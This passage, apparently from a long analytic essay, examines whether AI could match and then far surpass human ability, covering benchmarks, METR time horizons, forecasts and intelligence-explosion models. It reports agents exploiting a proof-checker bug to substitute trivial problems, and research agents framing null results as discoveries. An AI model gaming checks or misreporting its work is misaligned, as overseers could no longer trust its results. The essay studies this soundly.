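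A person who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always solve simpler problems, so we expect one skill to predict another. Mitchell argues that this expectation fails for AI, and that a good test score is therefore weaker evidence of ability in a model than in a person. Sutskever, who is usually optimistic about these systems, has said that they "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that the problem is fundamental. Test scores can also mislead when a model has already seen the problems. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier ones.

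In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC, now known as ARC-AGI, which uses new problems to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to another grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. At the end of that year OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76%, or 88% with much more computation. Chollet's team released a harder version in March 2025. The leading models at first scored a few percent on it, and by the end of the year the best had passed 50%. A third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, and the leading models started below 1%.

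The sequence gives some support to each side. A rise in scores from 5% to 76% in a few months is hard to explain if models are fundamentally unable to handle new problems. But Chollet's team has twice designed tests that people find easy and the best models almost completely fail, which would be odd if the models learned new skills as people do. Even if this unevenness lasts, it is a better reason to doubt that AI could replace a whole office of people than to doubt the risk from a model that is excellent only at hacking.

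### Learning on the job

Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it. The model can use its context, the limited amount of text it can process at once, but doing so doesn't change the weights. A new employee knows the office far better after six months, while a model starts each new session with only the information about the office in the notes it receives.

Continually updating a model's weights is difficult because training a network on new material often damages what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers mostly work around this with longer contexts, searchable stores of documents, and agents that write notes for later sessions. These methods handle facts well but are probably worse for skills that people acquire through practice and can't easily write down.

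The models also need far more language than people do. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words by the age of twenty, while a model trained on ten trillion tokens sees roughly 50,000 times as much. In a reply that favours his own approach, LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. On this view, children are not such efficient learners, and text supplies too little data. But blind children receive none of that visual data and still grow up to reason normally, so the number of bytes can't be the main explanation.

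Inefficient learning matters less for a machine than for a person because a company can train a model once and then copy it. It matters more where little data exists, such as in a new branch of science or in dealing with a particular opponent.

### Concepts nobody has had yet

Alexander Lerchner of DeepMind thinks systems trained on human writing may never get beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues illustrate his "abstraction barrier" with a thought experiment about a model trained on as many tokens as modern models, but with only scientific content from before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack the ideas of calculus and universal gravitation.

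The network that predicted orbits without learning about force is small-scale evidence for this view. The family-tree network, which learned the concept of a generation without being taught it, is some evidence against it. Neither shows what a large model would do. The thought experiment is also not quite fair, because getting from medieval physics to relativity took thousands of people centuries, during which they built instruments and ran experiments.

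The hardest part of the objection to answer is the need for experiments. Someone has to test a new concept against the world, and a chemical reaction or a clinical trial can't be hurried. Genewein and colleagues accept that this could limit scientific progress to the speed of experiments. They add that even if no individual system got past human concepts, very many fast copies working together might still accomplish far more than any human organisation. Some harmful acts, such as stealing money or shutting down a power grid, also require no new concepts.

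### Marking superhuman work

Where a computer can't check a model's answers, developers can use human raters, but raters become less useful as the model's work gets better than their own. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible reasons progress could stall.

Automatic graders also have faults, and capable systems find them. In one study, a group of agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. If training had rewarded those false proofs, it would have taught the system to exploit the bug rather than to do mathematics. Some agents reported the cheating without being asked, so AI might also help to police such tests.

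One suggested remedy is to have AI design the tests. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tried this in 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), its staff judged none of the models' proposed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If these results hold up, people will have to supply the tests for some time.

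### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants to replace text prediction rather than repair it. In a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained only on language "will never approximate human intelligence", however long it is trained. That same year, he proposed an alternative called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

In a video of a car driving past a tree on a windy day, a model that has to predict every pixel of the next frame will use much of its capacity on the leaves, whose movements nobody can predict. A JEPA converts the current frame and the next frame into lists of numbers, and learns to predict the second list from the first and the agent's action. The lists can leave out the leaves and keep the car. To plan, the system predicts the results of several possible actions and chooses the one whose result comes closest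 to its goal. Training has to prevent the model from converting every frame into the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but useless.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, which LeCun worked on, showed in 2025 that the approach can work on a modest scale. It trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories that had not contributed to those recordings could then pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, though this is still a long way from general intelligence. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop such systems.

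His predictions about language models have done less well. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering questions about what happens to the object. Text contains many descriptions of furniture, trays and people carrying things, and a model can evidently combine them.

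Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that LeCun has drawn a sharp line where there is a gradual slope. A world model, in the formal sense, has a set of possible states, a set of actions and a rule for how each action changes the state. A language model fits this definition if the state is the text so far, the action is to choose a token and the rule is to add that token to the end. Several designs lie between the two:

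| What the model predicts | What it trains on |
|---|---|
| The next token | Internet text, about 10¹³ tokens |
| Several tokens at once | The same text |
| A summary of the text to come | The same text, lightly processed |
| Its own next internal state | The same text |
| The next state of the world, given an action (JEPA) | Recordings that show actions and their results, about 10⁹ samples |

The first four can use the whole internet, while the last has about a ten-thousandth as much data, so Dubois thinks the main obstacle to LeCun's plan is a lack of recordings. Developers already use some of the intermediate designs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained to predict several tokens at once, a method that improved results on one programming test by 15%.

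The formal part of Dubois's argument proves very little. Adding a token to the end of a text is a trivial rule, and the hard question is whether the network's internal numbers track the world the text describes. He relies on the Othello results as evidence that they do, but the taxi and orbit networks suggest they may not. His practical argument is better. If developers can move towards LeCun's design gradually and keep most of what they have, the failure of pure text prediction would not force them to start again.

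### What counts as the current architecture

Whether "current architectures" can reach human ability therefore depends on how much developers may change before the architecture stops being current.

| What stays the same | What developers may add | Can it match people? |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction alone | More text and computation | Very unlikely |
| Today's full recipe | More computation and practice problems | Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that it can't |
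| A large pretrained network at the core | Lasting memory, learning after release, practice in simulated worlds | Open |
| Neural networks of some kind | New designs and training methods, such as LeCun's | Possibly, but nobody can say when |

Two people can agree about all four rows and still seem to contradict each other if they are talking about different rows. LeCun's remark about language alone concerns the first row. Genewein and colleagues write that there is "relatively broad consensus" that today's recipe is insufficient for AGI, which concerns the second. They also think that the recipe may develop fairly smoothly towards AGI as researchers add the missing parts, which concerns the third. In a survey of 475 AI researchers that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very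 unlikely to produce AGI. A respondent who expected AGI within five years from a modest extension of current methods could have given that answer, though commentators often cite the figure as evidence that AGI is far off.

Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think that the third row could take capability a long way. Predicting a text and compressing it are the same problem, because a text that a model gives probability q can be stored in about −log₂ q bits. The ideal predictor would consider every computer program that could have produced the data so far and give shorter programs more weight. In Marcus Hutter's theory of universal AI, adding planning to such a predictor gives an agent that is in a certain sense as intelligent as possible. No computer could run this agent, but pretraining on a huge variety of text followed by practice in making decisions looks like a rough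 approximation of it. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. It gives no reason to think that a network of practical size will get close enough to the ideal.

On the other side, Bakshi's *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from computer science, anthropology, law and economics. Bakshi argues that scaling alone can't succeed because progress on one requirement doesn't amount to progress on the others. He is right that a high score on one kind of test doesn't show that a system meets the rest. But evolution produced humans, who meet them all, without selecting for each separately, so a single training process might also be enough if it were varied enough.

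### How long a task AI can complete

METR's best-known measurement is an attempt to express AI ability in ordinary units. It pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and security tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means that the model would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself usually needs much less time than that. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, collects some of the results:

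| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has grown faster since then, rising eighteenfold in the fourteen months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, or doubling every three to four months. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours would mean a doubling time of under five months.

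The doubling time matters for forecasts. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, a little over seven doublings from 12 hours. Models would reach it in mid-2030 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the summer of 2028 if each takes four.

The measure has weaknesses. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable because the best models solve most of the tasks. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

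Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty climbs steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes the rise from GPT-4 to o1 less impressive than it looks on METR's chart, and the faster rise after o1 more impressive.

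Critics object to the choice of tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that they cover only software and related work and that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than bigger models. That would matter for a claim about scaling alone, but tools are part of the systems people use. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that every task has to be one a computer can score, that none involves working with other agents and that few include penalties for mistakes. METR agrees with much of this. It says that its two-hour tasks are what a newcomer could do in two hours, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the overall quality of their work.

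OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The completion rate also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

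Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with the benchmark. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had estimated from Anthropic's internal scores that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam calculates that the real work tasks models complete with 80% success are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He estimates that the benchmark overstates these lengths 33-fold and 41-fold respectively, and that the gap has been growing.

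He is right that the benchmark is a poor guide to everyday work, but the 80% standard exaggerates the difference. In OpenAI's figures, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the overall success rate greatly changes the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. If one task in ten fails because of unclear instructions, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80%, which may be possible only on short tasks. Naam adjusted for this, but he had to estimate the size of the adjustment. At around 50% success, OpenAI's agents manage tasks of about two hours, which is well below Todd's estimate but much longer than 16 minutes.

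*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America. There is therefore strong support for the claim that models will keep improving on well-defined, checkable tasks, but much less for the broader claim in step 3 that the improvement will spread to most cognitive work. OpenAI's figures do, however, show models improving quickly at real work too.

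### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. In a large 2022 survey, AI researchers estimated an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later, 2,778 researchers answered the same question and the date was 2047, so one year of progress had moved it thirteen years earlier. Superforecasters who thought another Millennium problem was unlikely to be solved in 2026 were also too cautious.

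*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Naam reports that in its fast version, models would by now complete software tasks that take people months. That forecast was closer to the benchmark trend than to what companies see in practice, and he estimates that it overstated performance on real work by more than a hundredfold. *AI 2027* had warned that benchmark results and practical performance might differ.

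Forecasters shortened their estimates again in November 2026. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-specified tests was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as now expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the basis for METR's conclusion. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

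The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility, though he puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research by then at under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he criticises both those who dismiss the possibility and those who now treat it as the expected outcome. He points out that when growth is exponential, a small error in the estimated rate makes a large difference to the predicted date.

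## Whether AI can improve itself far past human level

If step 3 is right, machines will one day do most cognitive work about as well as people. Humanity might then have decades to adjust, or the machines might be far ahead within a few years. According to step 4, they would pull far ahead, mainly because designing better AI is itself cognitive work.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI could improve itself far past human level in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence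 far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good began with a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so he didn't explain how engineers would get there from one that merely matches people. He also assumed that the improvements would stay large. If a machine finds a 10% improvement, its successor a 5% one, the next a 2.5% one, and so on, the improvements never stop, but together they add only about 21%.

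David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, tried to fill both gaps in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" was a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
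2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Every premise includes an exception for anything that might prevent it, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Chalmers supported the first premise by pointing out that brains are physical systems and that evolution produced them without foresight, so engineers should eventually be able to build something as capable.

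The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers expected engineers to use an extendible method, meaning one they can improve bit by bit. Human reproduction is not extendible, because parents have no way of adjusting it to produce an intelligence much greater than a human's. Training neural networks looks extendible, since developers can add chips, data and better algorithms, but it may stall on tasks where nobody can judge answers that are better than their own.

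The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the original, assuming such a scale makes sense. Chalmers noted that Turing could design computers and most people can't, although the difference in intelligence is fairly modest. But a comparison between two people covers only a small part of the range over which the thesis has to hold. Most of the dispute about step 4 is about this premise.

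### A thought experiment or a forecast?

Cal Newport of Georgetown University thinks people who worry about rogue AI have turned a hypothetical into a prediction without gaining any evidence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he writes that they spent years asking what would happen if such a machine existed, then began asking after ChatGPT came out what will happen when it exists. He compares them to someone who lectures a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining how anybody will clone one. When pressed, he writes, they reply that a slightly smarter AI will build a smarter one, and so on. Newport calls this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand", because nobody knows how to make current systems powerful enough to build cutting-edge successors on their own. His later essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*,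 adds that superintelligence, if possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away".

This is a fair criticism of Good, whose argument contains no method for building anything, but less fair to Chalmers, who stated his premises so that people could dispute them one at a time. Newport's supporting evidence is also out of date. When he wrote the first essay, he could say that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations, but OpenAI's agents now launch and monitor some of the company's training runs.

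A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models replied under the first essay. He argued that human brains must run on some kind of algorithm, and that running that algorithm on chips would add enough speed and scale to amount to superintelligence, even without self-improvement. I think he is right about the logic of step 4, but the difficulty moves back to step 3, because someone still has to discover the algorithm.

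### The feedback loop as an equation

Economists who study innovation have a way to make the third premise measurable. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies to AI a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, or how much research work AI can do on a given set of chips. E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how much harder it becomes to find improvements once researchers have made the easy ones.

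The ratio λ/β, called r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025).

If AI did all the research, E would depend on A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. Replacing E with A and setting β to 1 gives

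growth rate of A ∝ A^(r − 1)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r − 1). At r = 1.2 this factor is 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. At r = 0.7 it is 0.81, so each doubling takes about 23% longer. The last column below assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
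| 0.7 | 23% longer | 15 years |
| 0.83 | 13% longer | 9 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3 years |

So AI can keep improving itself while its progress slows. The exact percentages assume that β is 1. If λ is set to 1 instead, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last at r = 1.2 and 35% more at r = 0.7, but the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is still r = 1.

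At r = 1.2, the formula taken literally gives infinite efficiency in just under four years, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues point out that friction normally slows this kind of growth long before it runs away, producing an S-shaped curve. A value of r above 1 therefore means progress would speed up at first. How far it would go depends on where the curve bends, and nobody knows where that is for AI research.

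The formula also holds the number of chips fixed. If companies keep adding chips, research effort grows faster than software efficiency, and progress can accelerate even with r below 1.

### Estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test every change and record how much it adds to the program's playing strength. Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent amounts of computing power and used the number of tests to measure research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. On these figures, there is about a one in eight chance that the true value is above 1.

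Epoch AI's central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. But each estimate relies on a single average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing in the field, and the uncertainty ranges included values below 1. Its central estimate for the American economy as a whole was only 0.25. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess and doesn't consider the evidence strong support for an explosion driven by software alone.

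In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden started from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into one, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. Because the range for r is so wide, these figures mainly express their uncertainty, but they do count against being sure whether progress would accelerate.

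### Thorstad on diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad argues that the hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence, and that such a strong claim needs far better evidence than its defenders have offered. One reason he gives for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that maintaining the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

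That figure doesn't imply that r is low. Over those four decades or so, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of the transistor count. Growing research effort can still produce large gains even as ideas become much harder to find. Thorstad's point is stronger for the wider economy, where each doubling of effort produced far less.

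He also questions whether efficiency is a good stand-in for intelligence. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points, so even explosive growth in computing power would raise the rating much more slowly. If research ability behaves like a chess rating, A could shoot up while each AI researcher improved only steadily.

I think this is his best argument, but it is hard to say how much it reduces the danger. A lead of 400 rating points means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player who gains 400 points a few times over has moved from the local club to beyond the world champion. So gentle growth in ratings can produce an overwhelming advantage in play. Greater efficiency would also make it possible to run more copies, even if each copy was hardly any smarter.

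### Experiments need chips

AI research takes computer time as well as thinking, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works. Suppose a project needs a week of thinking and then a week of running experiments. If machines did the thinking a thousand times faster, the project would still take just over a week, so it would go only about twice as fast.

Whether real research is like this depends on how far thinking can replace computing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using figures on staff, wages and research computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If one input can replace the other, a company should shift towards computing when it becomes cheap relative to researchers.

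In the basic model, the two inputs could replace each other fairly well, so an intelligence explosion remains possible. A second version assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the biggest models, because a trick that works on a small network may fail on a large one. In that version the inputs were complements, so a shortage of chips would hold back progress. The data cover only four companies over ten years, which is too little to show which version is right.

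Davidson replies that better researchers need less computing per discovery because they can choose experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from small models. Doubling software efficiency also allows twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. This argument works for improvements that show up in small tests, but it is rather weak for those that appear only at full scale.

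People inside the companies evidently value both computing power and research labor. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. When a separate question asked about staff, the median answer was 40% of the team. Researchers who thought only computing power mattered would not have offered to give up 30% of it.

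### Copies, shared learning and better data

Many copies of a human-level system could together form a superhuman organisation, even if the system never rewrote itself. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year for another decade, then for every instance developers run today, they could run more instances than there are people in the world. This assumes that spending holds up and that instances don't get more expensive to run, though the best ones may well do so.

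Copying is already happening on a small scale. In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Hinton considers shared learning the more important advantage. When developers train a large model, thousands of chips hold identical copies of it, each processing different text. Each copy calculates how its text would change the weights. The system averages these changes and applies the average to all the copies, so each one learns from text that only the others have read. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so a connection strength from one would be useless in another.

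At Hinton's figure of about 100 bits a sentence, a person would need ten billion sentences to pass on a trillion bits, or about 1,600 years of nonstop talking at one sentence every five seconds. This comparison somewhat overstates the machines' advantage, because most of the bits in a weight update are noise or repetition, while a good sentence may be very useful. Copies of a model also share learning mainly during training at present. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so a thousand copies working in different offices don't pool what they learn unless the developer collects the records and trains on them.

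Groups of agents bring another kind of gain, because they can divide up a problem, try many approaches and keep what works, as about 10,000 agents did on the Navier–Stokes problem. But copies of one model tend to overlook the same mistakes, even when they explore a huge number of ideas, so such groups are most useful where something outside them, such as a proof checker, can catch those mistakes.

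Better training data may be the least dramatic route to self-improvement and the one furthest along. A model produces better solutions when it reasons for longer. Its developer can pick out the correct ones and train the next model on them, so the next model starts with abilities that its predecessor had only when it reasoned at length. Genewein and colleagues think this kind of improvement is plausibly happening already. It works only where a person or an automated check can identify the good answers.

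### Research that a computer can score

Several groups have tested how well AI does AI research, and the results are most impressive where a computer can score the work. In an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, Anthropic had a weak model teach a stronger one and measured how much of its potential the stronger model reached. A score of 0 meant it did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

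The agents worked for 800 hours in total, far more than two people can work in a week, so the comparison was uneven. But at $22 an hour, the extra hours would matter little to most employers.

In a later Anthropic study, agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including some that safety researchers already had tests for. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and kept whatever scored well. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* reports that the agents' best methods beat those experienced researchers had proposed, within six hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. However, a method can raise the score on a test of good behaviour without making the model behave better anywhere else.

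Agents have done less well at producing a complete, usable model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on a single chip to turn small pretrained models into useful assistants. The best agent averaged 23.2% on the tests, compared with 51.1% for the versions released by the models' developers, who had far more time and chips.

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from what The Decoder calls a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Here one AI system helped build another, though not its own successor.

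### Research that needs judgment

Most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve its score on a fixed metric that a computer calculates. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that much AI research has no such score. Researchers also have to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle a question, and recognise when an approach has failed and they should start over.

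A test of this kind of work used the central questions of two strong unpublished papers, so that an agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra money for chips and full access to the internet. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who had spent months on the same question then graded the result.

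The human graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original researchers. But they tested the ideas on tiny or made-up datasets, found no effect and presented this as a discovery. In both runs the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, never really changed course and finished with more than half of its budget for model use unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get regular reviews from other AI systems. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

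Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them. Some graders may also have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan are well-known sceptics about explosive progress, so a reader may want other groups to repeat the work. But Kapoor and Narayanan released the reviews, and a second attempt at one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways. The more serious limit is that stronger models have come out since.

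The failures matter for step 4 because a self-improving system has to recognise which changes are improvements. Suppose an AI proposes 100 changes to its successor and five of them help. Even a test that seems accurate, accepting 90% of the good changes and only 10% of the bad ones, will accept four or five good changes and nine or ten bad ones. About two thirds of the accepted changes will then be useless or harmful. Lowering that proportion takes a better test rather than faster proposals, and designing good tests is one of the things the models have done worst at.

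### Inside the companies

AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in October 2025 that Claude was writing about 90% of the code for most of the company's teams. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that this already amounts to automating a major part of AI research, especially as the models increasingly write the tests and check the code too.

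The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up a project, though. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI does nine tenths of that instantly, the project takes 64% as long as before. That is a useful speedup of about 1.6 times, but far less than the tenfold gain someone might expect from "90%". Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in the software industry, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

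OpenAI has published the most detailed figures about its own research. In September 2026 it announced an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Its research staff logged 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human work. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but the figure measures how long the agents ran. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown a matching rise in scientific results. Researchers ran more experiments than ever in August, but they also had more chips by then, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the agents. In more than half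 of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once.

Infobae's account of OpenAI's November report has better evidence on where the ideas come from. The researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to people and said that the models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described working out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the agent had identified key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Researchers in other areas still credited all the ideas to people. OpenAI's staff complain that the agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close checking, but one staff member had no confidence that people would keep their advantage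 in ideas for long.

These are the recollections of people who use the tools every day and whose employer sells them. They may overrate the tools, or underrate them out of pride in their own ideas. Anthropic goes further, according to The Decoder, and says that its people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, though it also says that nobody has achieved full self-improvement. METR (2026) warns that published examples of AI contributing to AI research are mostly successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Measuring progress in finished models avoids that problem, but it detects an acceleration only after it has happened. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which is the most direct estimate so far. A doubling is compatible with either an explosion or a single large step up, because the formula gives a one-off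 gain from better tools whether r is 0.7 or 1.2.

### Forecasts of an explosion

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project is the best-known group that expects AI self-improvement to take off soon. For his forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027 to come true, agents would have to learn in about a year to do what they failed at in July, such as noticing that a research project is going nowhere and starting a better one. The returns to research and the supply of chips would then have to be high enough for progress to keep accelerating.

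The forecasting company FutureSearch is more cautious. It estimates a chance of about 30% that Google DeepMind will report by late 2027 that it has crossed one of its own thresholds for AI research. DeepMind has one threshold for AI that automates the research and another for AI that speeds it up, and it said that Gemini 4 Argon, one of its autumn models, had reached neither. Crossing a threshold would still leave r unknown, but it would give researchers their first chance to measure r directly, by checking whether each doubling of software efficiency took more or less time than the one before.

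## Whether greater intelligence would bring power over people

If AI did come to do its own research, the result could be a system that thinks far better than any person. Step 5 is the claim that such a system could take power that people could not take back. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued about this in print from September to November 2026. The exchange began when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he thinks such debates reward zingers rather than truth. He set out his arguments in the letter instead and stood by his claim that most stories of AI doom are "preposterous".

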